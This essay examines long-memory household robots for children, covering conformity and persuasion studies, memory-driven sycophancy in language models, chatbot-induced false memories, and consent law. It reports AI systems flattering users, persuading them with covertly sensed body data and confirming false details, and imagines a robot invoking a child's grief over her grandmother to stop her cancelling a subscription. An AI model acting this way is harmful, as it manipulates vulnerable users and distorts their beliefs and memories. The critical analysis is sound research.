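A robot has more influence over a child who tends to accept what it tells her. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, tested this tendency with a task devised by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people say which of three lines is as long as a fourth. The correct answer is obvious, but sometimes the rest of the group first gives the same wrong answer. The researchers tested 43 British children aged 7 to 9, either alone or after three Nao robots had answered. When the robots were wrong, the children with robots made significantly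 more mistakes than those who were alone, and 74 percent of those mistakes matched the robots' answer. Adults doing the same task followed a group of people but not the robots.

The children had only just met the robots, so their conformity had nothing to do with memory or attachment. The study also didn't test children who answered after other children, so it can't show whether robots have more or less influence than classmates. The children may really have been deferring to the adult who brought the robots. In *Who will you imitate?*, a school study in which a Nao robot made odd movements during an imitation game, children said they had copied the robot more than the videos showed. Children's own accounts of a robot's influence may therefore be unreliable.

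Teenagers can also give in to a robot that insists on a wrong answer. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026), 22 Swedish students, averaging 16 and a half years old, solved a geometry problem with a talking robot head. All of them produced evidence for the correct solution, that one angle was twice another. The robot then insisted that it was four times as large. Three students agreed at once, eleven gave in after a debate, and eight held out.

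That is a high rate for material they had recently studied in class, but the study was small and exploratory. A hidden operator chose the robot's lines, 19 of the 22 students were male, and the study had no human arguer for comparison. Some students may also have agreed just to end the argument. The researchers had deliberately avoided flattery, claims of authority and appeals to what other students thought, so the robot relied mainly on bad arguments presented calmly. A robot that had known the students for ten years could also have used what it knew about them, but nobody has tested whether that would make a difference.

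### Whether personal data makes a model more persuasive

Evidence that knowing someone makes it easier to persuade them is mixed, and it comes from studies of adults and language models without a robot body. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested three ways of giving models information about the person they were talking to, including that person's opinion and the reasons for it. Personalisation helped, but only a little compared with using a larger model or training it to persuade. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both. So a robot that relies on outdated memories of Ana, such as her childhood love of rabbits, may be less persuasive than one that doesn't know her.

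Data about the person's current state may matter more. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 adults wearing virtual-reality headsets argued with a chatbot that took the opposite side on topics they cared about. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received data on their heart rate and pupil size. At first, participants rated its persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 with the data and 2.33 without. Over the whole study, they moved towards the chatbot's position in 53 percent of conversations with the data and 26 percent without.

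The experiment had only 24 participants, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. When the chatbot had the data, it also received an extra instruction to work out the person's state and adapt its tone. It asked fewer questions in those conversations, so a more assertive style may explain some of the difference. Still, the experiment suggests that a system can gain influence from signals that people don't know they are giving, and a household robot with a camera and a microphone could pick up many of them.

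None of these experiments involved children or years of past interaction. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) calls for systematic tests of personalisation and studies that follow people over time.

### Memory and flattery

There is better evidence that memory makes language models agree too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chats from 38 American students, then asked five models for personal advice with and without information from those chats. A memory profile of the user increased overly agreeable answers by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. Some models also became more agreeable after long invented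 conversations that had nothing to do with the user, so knowledge of the person can't be the whole explanation.

The way a system stores memories can also affect how often it goes along with a user's mistaken beliefs. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief, then asked models a related question. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without the history switched to the answer that suited the user's mistake. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7 percent of the time when it could read the whole earlier conversation. With three commercial memory systems, which extract short notes from a conversation, the rate was between 18.1 and 41.2 percent. On science and medical questions, the rate stayed below 4 percent in every case.

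Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the way systems extract notes from conversations. Suppose Ana, at nine, says it is fine to leave Mia out of a game because Mia is annoying, and the robot objects. A system that keeps only short notes may store "Ana thinks it is fine to leave Mia out" and drop the objection. A month later, the robot uses this note when Ana asks whom to invite to her party. Accurate notes also helped, often leading models that had been wrong to the right answer. Notes did much less harm when the user had admitted the mistake in the original conversation. Keeping the assistant's side of the conversation, or summarising the whole of it, greatly reduced the problem, so developers can fix at least some of it.

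A model can also flatter a person by affirming how she sees herself. *PersistBench* (2026), a set of tests for models with long-term memory, checks whether a model affirms the self-image suggested by its stored profile. For a child who is still working out who she is, this may matter more than agreement about facts. If Ana once said she was no good at maths, a robot that keeps sympathising may help to make it true. Both *PersistBench* and Bensal and colleagues used constructed memories, and no study has measured how years of such agreement affect a child.

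### Ana cancels the service

Ana is now fourteen and hardly uses the robot. Her parents have let her decide whether to keep it, and one evening she tells it to cancel the service. The robot replies that it has been thinking about the night her grandmother died, when it stayed and talked with Ana until she fell asleep.

Everything in this reply may be true except the word "thinking", so rules against deception would barely apply to it. It is still manipulative, because the robot gives no reason to keep the service and brings up her grief when doing so most benefits the company. A robot whose memory was wiped daily could still beg her to stay or hint at a secret, but it couldn't use its memory of that night.

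One possible rule is that an appeal is acceptable only if it would still work if the user knew its purpose. Suppose the robot added, "I mention this because customers who think about such a night cancel less often." Ana would probably be disgusted, and the appeal would fail. Suppose instead the robot warned her that cancelling would delete the recordings of her grandmother's voice, and explained how to save them first. The warning would be just as useful if the robot added that it was telling her so that she didn't lose them by accident. The rule therefore allows the robot to mention her grandmother when that helps Ana decide.

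The rule should also cover messages that software selected because they kept other customers from leaving. Nobody may ever have had a purpose in mind for such a message, so the company should have to disclose what result the software was optimising for. Distracting a small child during an injection works only if she doesn't know the purpose at the time, but she can hear about it afterwards without feeling wronged. The rule should therefore allow disclosure afterwards and, for a child too young to judge, disclosure to an adult who looks after her.

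Telling people about the influence may not protect them. When Wei and colleagues told participants halfway through that the chatbot could read their bodies, its advantage in rated persuasiveness shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but there was no clear sign that its effect on their opinions also shrank. The study was too small to rule out such a drop, and the conversations after the disclosure always came last, so tiredness or practice may have affected the ratings. Still, people may think less of a tactic once they know about it and yet remain influenced by it. The rule therefore works better as a way for designers to decide which messages a robot may send than as a notice to the child.

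It also misses some open pressure. In the experiments on goodbyes, people stayed even when the tactic was obvious, often out of politeness. Ana might see what the robot is doing and still feel too guilty to cancel. A second condition would deal with this by barring the robot from using a child's grief or fear to influence a decision from which its maker profits. Whether the law should ban such designs belongs in the discussion of design rules.

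Both conditions allow the robot to mention that night in some situations. Guo and colleagues distinguish between permission to keep a memory, to use it in a particular situation and to mention it openly. One app user they interviewed described a companion that kept returning to a painful experience even though the user was trying to move on. Ana might want the robot to keep the memory, and to talk about it when she misses her grandmother, but not to bring it up when she is cancelling a subscription.

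### Parents appeal to shared history too

The obvious objection is that families do this all the time. A mother whose teenage daughter wants to skip a family visit might remind her who sat up with her when she was ill. If a mother is allowed to do this, it seems odd to forbid a robot from doing it.

For one thing, parents shouldn't always do it either. If the mother brings up the illness only because she knows guilt works, she is manipulating her daughter, and her appeal would also fail the disclosure test. But she often has a real reason. She gave up her sleep, she will be hurt if her daughter stays away, and people owe something to those who have cared for them. The robot didn't give up sleep to care for Ana, and there is no good evidence that cancelling would hurt it. Danaher might reply that a robot that had acted caringly for ten years deserves the benefit of the doubt. Even then, Ana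 would need to know whether the appeal came from the robot or from a company that wanted to keep a customer.

The mother's appeal also differs from the robot's because she hasn't tested several versions on thousands of other daughters, and Ana knows her well enough to recognise when she is exaggerating. Parents have far more power over a child than any robot, and some misuse it for years. But a mother who keeps exploiting the past risks losing her daughter's trust, which she presumably wants to keep for life, whereas a company loses little by upsetting a customer who was about to leave anyway.

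## The robot's record and the child's own memory

Bringing up a grandmother's death to keep a customer is a deliberate misuse of the past. Even without that aim, a robot could change how Ana remembers her childhood, because she will be learning to remember while the robot is recording those same years.

Autobiographical memory is a person's memory of particular events in her own past, linked into a story about who she is. It develops late. *Culture and Language in the Emergence of Autobiographical Memory* (Fivush and Nelson, 2004) reports that adults' earliest memories date from an average age of three to four. Adults also have fewer memories from before age seven than ordinary forgetting would predict, and their memories become continuous only from about four and a half. As an adult, Ana will probably remember only a few scenes from the year her robot arrived, while the robot may have hundreds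 of entries about that year that she can't check against her own memory.

Children recall events long before they turn four, but they don't yet connect them to themselves as people with a past. In an experiment that Fivush and Nelson describe, a researcher secretly put a sticker on a child's head during a game and showed the child a video of it a few minutes later. Most children recognised themselves and noticed the sticker. The four- and five-year-olds then tried to take it off their heads, but very few of the three-year-olds did.

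### How families teach children to remember

Children learn much of this skill by talking about the past with adults. In *Defending the narrative self*, Schechtman (2026) gives the example of a child who says "strawberries" at bedtime. The parent turns the word into a story with cause and effect, other people's feelings and a future by adding where they bought the strawberries, recalling that the child made her brother sad by not sharing them, and asking whether she wants some on her birthday cake.

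Some parents ask many questions about past events and add details, a style psychologists call elaborative, while others ask few questions and repeat themselves. Children of elaborative parents later tell richer stories about their own lives. *Origins of Mother-Child Reminiscing Style* notes that both experiments and long-term observation support this link, which makes it less likely that talkative parents simply have talkative children. According to Fivush and Nelson, Western mothers tend to focus on the child's own actions and feelings, while Eastern mothers tend to focus on the group and on moral lessons. A robot with one built-in style would use it with every family, whatever their culture.

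These conversations also include arguments. A mother says that Ana was scared on the roller coaster, and Ana insists that she liked it. Fivush and Nelson think that such disagreements show a child that a memory is one person's view of an event, that other people may have a different view, and that hers belongs to her.

### When the robot has a transcript

A robot with a searchable record could end the argument about the roller coaster in a second by playing back Ana's screams. The family still wouldn't know whether she was enjoying herself, and Ana would lose a chance to defend her own version.

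The robot or its maker stores a record of an event, while a person reconstructs her memory of it each time she recalls it, changing it in the process. Schechtman argues that this is often useful. A memory distilled from several similar occasions can serve a person better than an exact replay of one, and people reinterpret old events in light of what they have since learned. If Ana's fear of the dark softens over the years into a funny story about a lamp called "the guard", nothing has gone wrong with her memory, but the robot's entry will still have the emotion score from the night she said she was afraid.

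Human memory is also more accurate than its reputation suggests. *Accuracy and reconstruction in autobiographical memory* (Fivush and Grysman, 2023) describes studies that compared people's memories with diaries they had kept at the time. People mixed up similar events and got sequences wrong, but they usually remembered the gist and many of the details correctly, even after decades.

The robot's record is less accurate than it seems, because transcripts and short notes leave things out. The robot may also rely on its own mistakes. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) describes an AI agent whose text memory researchers deliberately corrupted. The agent flagged random text, including passages from *Moby-Dick*, as out of place, and in one run it wrote 112 notes marking content as corrupted. But it treated plausible wrong details as fact. The mistakes in a family robot's record would probably be plausible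 ones, such as a note that Ana was sick at the wedding when it was her brother.

The robot's choice of what to mention matters as much as its accuracy. According to Fivush and Grysman, people better remember the parts of an experience they have talked about, even once, and tend to forget the rest. So by selecting which entries to bring up, the robot also influences which events Ana will remember. With a formula like Kim's, each mention of an event makes another mention more likely, and it would also strengthen Ana's memory of the event. After some years, Ana and the robot might agree that fear of the dark was a large part of her childhood, mainly because the robot kept mentioning it.

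The nightly-wiped robot could still ask Ana where she went on Saturday and who was there, because it doesn't need to know the answer to ask a good question. It would have to rely on her account, which would leave her in control of the story. But it couldn't help when she got stuck, and Fivush and Grysman cite studies in which adults who recalled accurate details with children often improved the children's later accuracy. Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of robot in conversations like these.

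### Could the record be part of Ana's memory?

Someone who consulted the record all her life might stop thinking of it as separate from her own memory. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that an outside record can literally be part of a person's mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. Inga has an ordinary memory. Both want to visit a museum on 53rd Street. The argument goes roughly like this:

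1. Inga believes that the museum is on 53rd Street even before she thinks about it, because the information is in her memory, ready to guide what she does.
2. The entry in Otto's notebook does the same job for Otto.
3. Whatever does the same job as a belief in explaining what a person does is itself a belief of that person.
4. The entry is therefore one of Otto's beliefs, and the notebook is part of Otto's mind.

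"The Extended Mind" also describes a twin of Otto who once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. The twin's brain is exactly like Otto's, but the twin walks to the wrong street. On this view, the two have different beliefs, and anyone who alters the notebook alters what its owner believes.

The philosopher Brie Gertler accepts that the argument is valid but does not accept its conclusion, partly because the same reasoning would also apply to things we should be very reluctant to count as part of a mind. Clark and Chalmers limit this danger by listing four features that make Otto's case a clear one, and a company-run robot does badly on most of them.

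| Feature | Otto's notebook | Ana's robot |
|---|---|---|
| The owner rarely acts without consulting it | Otto carries it everywhere | It stays at home, and Ana decides most things without it |
| The information is easy to get at | Otto opens the notebook | It depends on the robot, the servers and the subscription, and software picks the few entries that come up |
| The owner accepts the information automatically | Yes | Likely at five, doubtful at sixteen |
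| The owner once consciously accepted it, and stored it for that reason | Otto wrote every entry | Software chose and worded the entries, and Ana has never seen most of them |

A designer could improve some of these answers by storing the memory locally, giving Ana access to it on her phone and asking her to approve each entry. Clark and Chalmers also doubt that the fourth feature is strictly necessary. So a robot's record could in principle become part of someone's memory. Ana would come closest to accepting the record automatically at five, when she is least able to notice a mistake.

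The maker's control is harder to remove by design. Clark and Chalmers answer worries about tampering by pointing out that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain too, and that this possibility doesn't stop her from having beliefs. But surgeons don't routinely do this, whereas software companies change their products all the time. If a newer model rewrote all the old summaries overnight, the company would probably treat it as routine maintenance.

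For now, the robot's record is more like a witness's notes than a part of Ana's memory. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. We can accept much of that without settling where the mind ends, because anyone who secretly changes a record wrongs a person who relies on it and can't check it.

### How a confident witness changes other people's memories

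Several experiments show that conversational AI can give adults false memories. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, known for showing how easily leading questions distort eyewitnesses' memories, co-authored the three below.

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 adults a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery. They then randomly assigned 50 people to each of four groups. One group answered no questions. The others answered 25 questions, five of them misleading, such as one about where the robbers had parked their car when they had arrived on foot. Of these three groups, one answered in a written survey, one answered a chatbot that read out a script, and one answered a GPT-4 chatbot that commented on each answer. Everyone then took a memory test and repeated it a week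 later.

| Group | False memories at once (out of 5) | False memories after a week (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Written survey | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Chatbot with a language model | 1.82 | 1.84 |

People who had talked to the language model immediately accepted 36 percent of the false details, more than three times the rate among people who were not questioned. After a week, the rate was only 1.8 times as high, because the people who were not questioned had made more mistakes of their own. Those who had talked to the language model were still more confident in their false memories.

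The researchers had instructed the language model to confirm wrong answers and elaborate on them, so the experiment shows the effect a misleading chatbot can have but doesn't measure how often ordinary chatbots mislead. The researchers also counted any answer on the "yes" side of a seven-point scale as a false memory. Some participants may have answered yes without picturing a car, just because they trusted what they thought was a police system.

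One exchange is uncomfortably similar to a family asking its robot about the past. A participant wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match "the records we have" and that few people had noticed the tattoo. No robber had a tattoo, but the participant later reported having seen one.

Pictures can have a similar effect. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 adults 24 photographs for two minutes, had them play Pac-Man, and then showed them a second set. For some of them, AI had altered 12 of the photographs in the second set, for instance by changing a woman's expression or adding a military vehicle. When asked about the originals of those 12, people who had seen the same photographs twice had an average of 2.3 false memories, compared with 3.8 for those who had seen altered pictures and 4.6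 for those who had seen five-second videos made from the altered pictures. People made these mistakes even though the second set was labelled as enhanced. A robot that tidies up family photographs, or animates one of a dead grandmother, could therefore mislead a family without anyone intending it.

In a later experiment with 180 people, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, found that discussing an article with a misleading chatbot produced significantly more false memories than reading a misleading summary of it. Conversation seems to strengthen the effect of false information. But the researchers tested people immediately, on material unrelated to their lives, as PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* points out.

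People often hold on to memories of their own lives more firmly, but not always. In Loftus's best-known study, a quarter of the participants came to believe an invented story that they had got lost in a shopping mall as children. Fivush and Grysman stress that the other three quarters did not. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of eight such studies, with 423 people, in which about 30 percent formed a false memory. The rate rose to 46 percent when researchers included details from the person's own life, asked them to imagine the event and showed them no photograph of it. A robot that remembers a family has plenty of personal details, although the analysis doesn't show how much such details raised the rate on their own.

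None of these results shows how a robot would affect a child's memory. Young children are highly suggestible, especially when asked leading questions, as *Parent–Child Reminiscing about Past Pain as a Preparatory Technique* notes. The ability to tell where a memory came from is still developing between the ages of three and eleven, according to *The self-memory system*. Both facts suggest the effect would be larger in children. But a child at home has parents and siblings who were there and can object, and an accurate robot might correct a false story the family has told for years. The experiment closest to Ana's situation is an earlier one that Chan and colleagues mention, in which a social robot gave people wrong information before a memory test. The robot influenced them about as much as a human did, but the material was a list of words.

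### A description of a seven-year-old

Even a perfectly accurate record could harm Ana if it kept her tied to an old description. In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future". Some rights, such as choosing a religion, belong to adults because only they can exercise them. But others can violate such a right in advance, so adults must keep it in trust for the child. Feinberg's example was a baby who can't yet walk: cutting off the baby's legs now would violate a right to walk down the street later. Applied to the robot, the argument might go like this:

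1. Adults have a right to decide for themselves what kind of person to be.
2. Other people can violate that right in advance, by closing off possibilities while the person is a child.
3. A record that keeps describing Ana as she was at seven, shy and bad at maths, affects how the robot, her family and Ana herself treat her.
4. This treatment makes it harder for her to become someone else.
5. Keeping and using the record in this way therefore violates her right, unless there is a very strong reason for it.

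Millum (2014), in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, disputes the second premise. Respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If Amitabh lends Bailu a pen today, it doesn't matter that he would refuse tomorrow. A small child isn't autonomous yet, so there is no decision to respect, and respect for autonomy doesn't rule out choosing for her. Millum also finds the example of the legs misleading, because cutting them off violates rights the baby already has and destroys an ability instead of removing some options. Ana's record removes no ability. If children had a right to keep every option open, almost any upbringing would violate it, since a child who spends her afternoons on the violin won't become a gymnast.

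This seems right as a criticism of Feinberg, but it does little to defend the robot. In a later article, *No right to an open future*, Millum says that the justified claims people make in the name of this right can rest on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights. Ana clearly has an interest in being able to change without hearing every day who she used to be, so the argument against the robot can start from that interest.

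The weak point is then the fourth premise, a factual claim that nobody has tested. Families also label children, and a label like "the shy one" can stick for decades without any database. A record might even free a child from a label. If Ana at fourteen is sure that she has always been hopeless at maths, the robot could play her a recording of herself at seven, begging for more sums.

A robot can store what it learns about a child as general descriptions or as dated events. "Ana is shy" is a description, and the robot keeps using it until something replaces it. "At a party in March, when she was seven, Ana hid behind the sofa" is an event that Ana can interpret for herself. A designer could keep the dated events but let general descriptions expire after some months unless new evidence supports them. Wiping the robot's memory every night would also stop it from relying on old descriptions,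 but then it couldn't play Ana recordings from earlier days.

### People who would lose most without a record

A child who moves through several foster homes may never meet an adult who can tell her what her first word was or why she has a scar on her knee. Social workers in some countries already make "life story books" for such children. If talking about shared events teaches children to remember, as Fivush and Nelson argue, these children miss that teaching as well as the facts about their past. A robot that moved with the child could tell her some of those facts and talk with her about events they shared, but it would also bring a record of her worst year into each new home.

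Relatives with dementia are the other clear case. Allen, Doyle and Roche (2020) note in *The Impact of Reminiscence on Autobiographical Memory, Cognition and Psychological Well-Being* that reminiscence therapy, in which people talk through their past with help, has improved autobiographical memory in older adults with memory impairment. *Teaching Elaborative Reminiscing to Support Autobiographical Memory and Relationships* suggests that the way parents draw out small children's memories may suit these adults too. Both works concern help given by people, not robots. But a robot that knew the names of Ana's grandmother's sisters could at least ask better questions than a new carer, and could teach the carer the names.

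Ana's grandmother might also come to depend on the record as completely as Otto does on his notebook. She would then be the family member least able to notice an error in it, so the case for keeping a history and protecting it from changes is strongest for her.

### Ana and her brother ask who is right

Sixteen-year-old Ana and her brother are arguing about the night her lamp broke, seven years earlier. She remembers that he threw it and that their father blamed her. He remembers that she knocked it off the shelf while hitting him. They ask the robot who is right.

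Suppose the robot has four entries. The first is a transcript of somebody shouting "You broke it!", with no reliable indication of who was shouting. The second is a description of a camera image, taken afterwards, of a lamp in pieces. The third is a note that a language model extracted: "Ana broke her lamp in a fight with her brother." The fourth is Ana's remark at bedtime a week later that she shouldn't have hit him.

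The worst answer the robot could give would be, "According to my records, Ana broke it." The note is only a model's guess from the transcript, but it would sound as authoritative as the chatbot's records of the tattoo. Ana might then come to remember breaking the lamp. Her bedtime remark is better evidence, but only that she hit her brother. She said it in confidence, and the robot shouldn't reveal it to him to settle an argument.

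Part of the argument is also about something no recording can settle. Ana's real complaint may be that their father always took her brother's side. *The Importance of Memory Specificity and Memory Coherence for the Self* notes that the ability to connect events into themes keeps developing throughout adolescence, so at sixteen Ana is still working out what such evenings meant. Her brother can disagree with her about that, and they may both learn something, but the conversation would probably end early if the robot decided who was right.

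The robot therefore has good reason to say nothing, but silence would be wrong in some families. If the argument were about whether their father had hit Ana, and everyone else denied it, the robot's record might be the only evidence supporting her. A robot that always refused to discuss the past would protect whichever family member insisted most forcefully on their own version of events.

A better rule is that the robot answers questions about what it recorded and doesn't judge who is right. It should first let Ana and her brother each say what they remember, because once they have heard the record they can't easily separate it from their own memories. It can then play or read out whatever both of them witnessed, which in the lamp case is the shout and the picture, and explain how each entry was made and what is missing. It should label the extracted note as a guess or leave it out. It should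 offer all of this only if somebody asks.

Who may correct the record depends on what is wrong with it. If the transcript has the wrong word, anyone who was there should be able to point it out, and the recording, if it still exists, can settle the matter. The note that Ana broke the lamp is an interpretation of her behaviour, so she should be able to have it withdrawn. Neither Ana nor her brother should be able to overwrite the other's account. Each could add their own, with a name and date, and the robot would have to mention both. Their father may correct entries for a small child, but not those about a quarrel he took part in. The company should be able to repair technical faults only if it leaves a visible note of what it changed. These rules don't cover deletion, such as when Ana wants the whole evening erased and her brother wants to keep it.

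The robot whose memory is wiped every night would have to say that it doesn't know. Ana and her brother would then have to settle the question themselves, which is probably good enough for a broken lamp.

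## Parental consent and the child who grows up

Ana and her brother never agreed to the recordings they are arguing over. Their parents agreed for them, probably by tapping through a few screens on the day the robot arrived. Ethicists call this proxy consent. Assent is the child's own agreement, which people may seek even where it has no legal force. Researchers who bring a robot into a home for an afternoon normally get both proxy consent and assent, but a company that sells a robot meant to stay for a whole childhood usually needs only the parent's permission.

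European data protection law sets four main conditions for valid consent. It must be informed, so the person knows what she is agreeing to. It must be specific, covering stated purposes and not purposes the company adds later. It must be free, so she doesn't lose something unrelated by refusing. And she must be able to withdraw it.

Ana's parents could meet all four conditions with a robot whose memory is wiped every night. They know roughly what it will do with today's conversation, and if they change their minds tomorrow, the conversation will already have been erased. But permission for any use of her conversations over several decades can't be informed or specific, because nobody knows what software will be able to infer in twenty years from the way a four-year-old talked. The parents may be free to refuse when they buy the robot, but less so once Ana loves it. They can withdraw their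 permission, but the EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities, notes in its guidelines on consent that whatever the company lawfully did before then remains lawful. Information that has entered a model's weights is also hard to remove.

Parents can sensibly agree to let the robot remember Ana's stories, even for many years, so that it can talk with her about them. The problem is that they can't meaningfully agree to uses nobody has invented yet.

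The children's robot Moxie shows how parental consent can stop being voluntary. *Moxie Robot* (2023), a review by the Mozilla Foundation, reports that parents could revoke their consent to data collection in an app, but the robot, which cost $800 on sale, would then stop working. The maker explained that Moxie relied on processing sound and video, which is true of any robot that listens. But a robot can process a sentence without storing it for ten years. If parents withdraw consent to the long-term memory, the maker could keep the robot working and have it delete its memories every night.

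### Why a parent's authority shrinks

Article 5 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires states to respect parents' right and duty to guide a child "in a manner consistent with the evolving capacities of the child". The purpose of this authority is to help the child exercise her own rights, so parents need less of it as she learns to exercise them herself.

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25* (2021) applies this idea to digital technology, including robotics and connected toys. It calls for consent from the child or, depending on the child's age and capacity, from a parent. Parents' monitoring should be proportionate and take account of the child's growing abilities. It also notes that children's competence develops unevenly. Ana can probably decide at six whether the robot may tell her grandmother about a lost tooth, but at fourteen she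 may still not understand what a company could do with ten years of recordings of her voice.

The general comment is non-binding guidance, and the United States has never ratified the Convention. The comment also can't remove the underlying conflict, which is that children generally want their freedom earlier and parents want to protect them for longer, according to Parenting for a Digital Future (2021), a blog at the London School of Economics.

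### The rules in force

Laws mostly go by age, which is easier to check than maturity. In the United States, the children's privacy rule, COPPA, protects children under 13. It covers connected toys, according to staff guidance from the FTC, which enforces it. Before collecting personal information from a child, a maker must get verifiable consent from a parent, for instance through a signed form, a card payment or a video call. The current text, in the eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, counts voiceprints and face templates as personal information. Since the 2025 amendments, a maker also needs separate consent to share a child's data with third parties, unless sharing it is integral to the service. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply, according to Mondaq's *FTC Finalizes Amendments to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act Rule*.

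COPPA already doesn't require parental consent if a service collects only a recording of a child's voice, uses it to answer her request and deletes it immediately. The nightly-wiped robot comes close to meeting these conditions, but it would keep recordings until the evening and probably has a camera.

In the European Union, Article 8 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets 16 as the age at which children can consent to an online service's use of their data without a parent, and lets countries lower it to 13. France chose 15, according to Baker McKenzie's *Online Age Assurance Update About EU and French Frameworks*. Britain, which kept its own version of the law after leaving the EU, uses 13. Wilson Sonsini's *What's Next for Age Assurance Laws in Europe* (2026) reported in May that the British government was consulting on a change. The article also describes a proposal to set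 a minimum age of 16 for AI companions but allow children to use them from 13 with parental consent.

Article 8 of the GDPR applies only when a company relies on consent and offers an online service directly to a child. The EDPB says it doesn't apply to a service offered only to adults, unless evidence such as marketing plans contradicts this. Only adults can buy UBTECH's humanoid U1, so UBTECH might argue that Article 8 doesn't apply, but its plan to donate units to children would weaken that argument.

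| | COPPA | GDPR, as the EDPB reads it |
|---|---|---|
| A parent must consent until the child is | 13 | 13 to 16, depending on the country |
| The company changes what it does with the data | New parental consent for any material change | New consent if the processing changes considerably |
| A parent withdraws consent | The company may end the service | Withdrawing must be as easy as consenting and must not lower the level of service |
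| The child reaches the age | No provision | The old consent stays valid, but the child can withdraw it and the company must tell her so |

When a child turns 13, COPPA stops covering her new conversations with the robot. The rule doesn't require the company to tell her about the earlier ones or let her review them, though it forbids keeping them indefinitely. Some state laws may give her more rights.

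In Europe, the permission Ana's parents gave continues if she does nothing. CIPL's *GDPR Implementation in Respect of Children's Data and Consent* (2018), a white paper from an industry-backed think tank, argued for this. One good reason for it is that a teenager who overlooked a message could otherwise lose nine years of shared history. But Ana has never agreed to anything, and the GDPR doesn't normally accept silence as consent. The requirement to ask for consent again when the processing changes may protect her better. If her parents allowed a robot to tell bedtime stories and it now comments on her moods, their permission probably doesn't cover that.

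### The people nobody asked

A family robot also hears people who never saw its settings. Moxie's privacy policy warned that the robot might record anyone in range. Xu, Michaelis and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Robots for Families*, put a mobile robot in eight homes for about four days to remind people of chores and bedtimes. In one home, it reminded a boy about his screen time while he and a visiting friend were reading a book. The robot normally sent a picture to an AI model in the cloud before giving such a reminder, so the friend's picture presumably went there too. The paper describes getting consent from the parents and assent from the children who took part, but it describes no similar step for guests.

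Ana's parents can give permission for her brother as well, but that doesn't settle what she may learn from the robot about him. If her nine-year-old friend Mia talks to the robot in the United States, its maker should in principle have consent from Mia's parents, but in practice nobody will get it during a visit such as a birthday party. If Ana tells the robot about Mia, COPPA covers the information, but Ana's parents, not Mia's, can review and delete it. COPPA doesn't cover what Ana's grandmother tells the robot, because it protects only information collected from children. In Europe, the grandmother has rights over her own data, but she can hardly use them if she doesn't know that the robot kept anything.

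The robot could avoid storing anything from guests by comparing each voice with those of family members who have agreed to be recognised, and discarding whatever doesn't match. Ana could still tell the robot about Mia's troubles after Mia has gone home. Children have always written about their friends in diaries, and it would be absurd to require Mia's permission for that. But nobody else normally processes a diary, so the maker should at least not build a profile of Mia from what Ana says.

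Matters get worse if Ana's parents separate and she takes the robot back and forth, because each parent then has a listening device in the other's home. COPPA lets a parent review any personal information collected from the child, and its text doesn't distinguish between what she said in one home and in the other, so her father could ask to read what she said about her mother's new partner. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child warns that a child's privacy may be vital when parents are in conflict over her care. It also points out that technology helps separated families stay in touch, which is a reason not to ban the robot from one home. The robot could instead keep a separate memory for each home and let Ana decide what to share between them.

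### When the robot works like a baby monitor

Parents and children who live together can also disagree about what the robot should report. Xu, Cagiltay and colleagues (2026, *Designing Robots to Support Parent-Child Connections*) first took robots into six homes for a couple of hours each, then studied 20 other families in a laboratory laid out like a living room and a playroom. Ten of these families made video calls between the rooms through the robot, while for the other ten the robot recorded 30-second clips and offered to send them to the person in the other room.

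All ten families with the clips talked about using the robot for monitoring, but only four of the ten with video calls did. The families with clips often compared the robot to a security camera or a baby monitor, and many meant this as praise. But six of them also raised privacy concerns, compared with two of the families with calls. A robot with a long memory is closer to the clips, which someone can keep and watch later, than to a call, where the person who answers knows who is watching.

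Some children repeatedly started contact with their parents, while others declined most requests to share a video. Older children seemed more sensitive to being recorded without being asked. The researchers propose "negotiated visibility", in which parents and children both influence what the robot can see, and when and with whom it shares this. The robot would show clearly when it is recording, and a child could pause it or refuse. As the child matured, the robot would leave more of the initiative to her.

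This is a sensible proposal, but nobody has tested it yet. The laboratory visits lasted at most an hour and a half, and the families came from a university's staff mailing list. With a robot that remembers, the negotiation would also have to cover past events, because refusing a clip today does little for Ana if her mother can ask next month what the robot saw.

In the four-day study with reminders, the robot had no power to report to parents. One boy said it didn't motivate him much: "After all, it won't hit me... unless it tells my parents." Xu and colleagues suggest involving parents to make reminders more effective, but warn about privacy within the household. Another boy spent most of his time on his tablet upstairs, where the robot couldn't go, possibly to escape its reminders about screen time. If a robot regularly informs on children, they will probably learn to avoid it, and their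 parents will then find out less.

### What children tell robots

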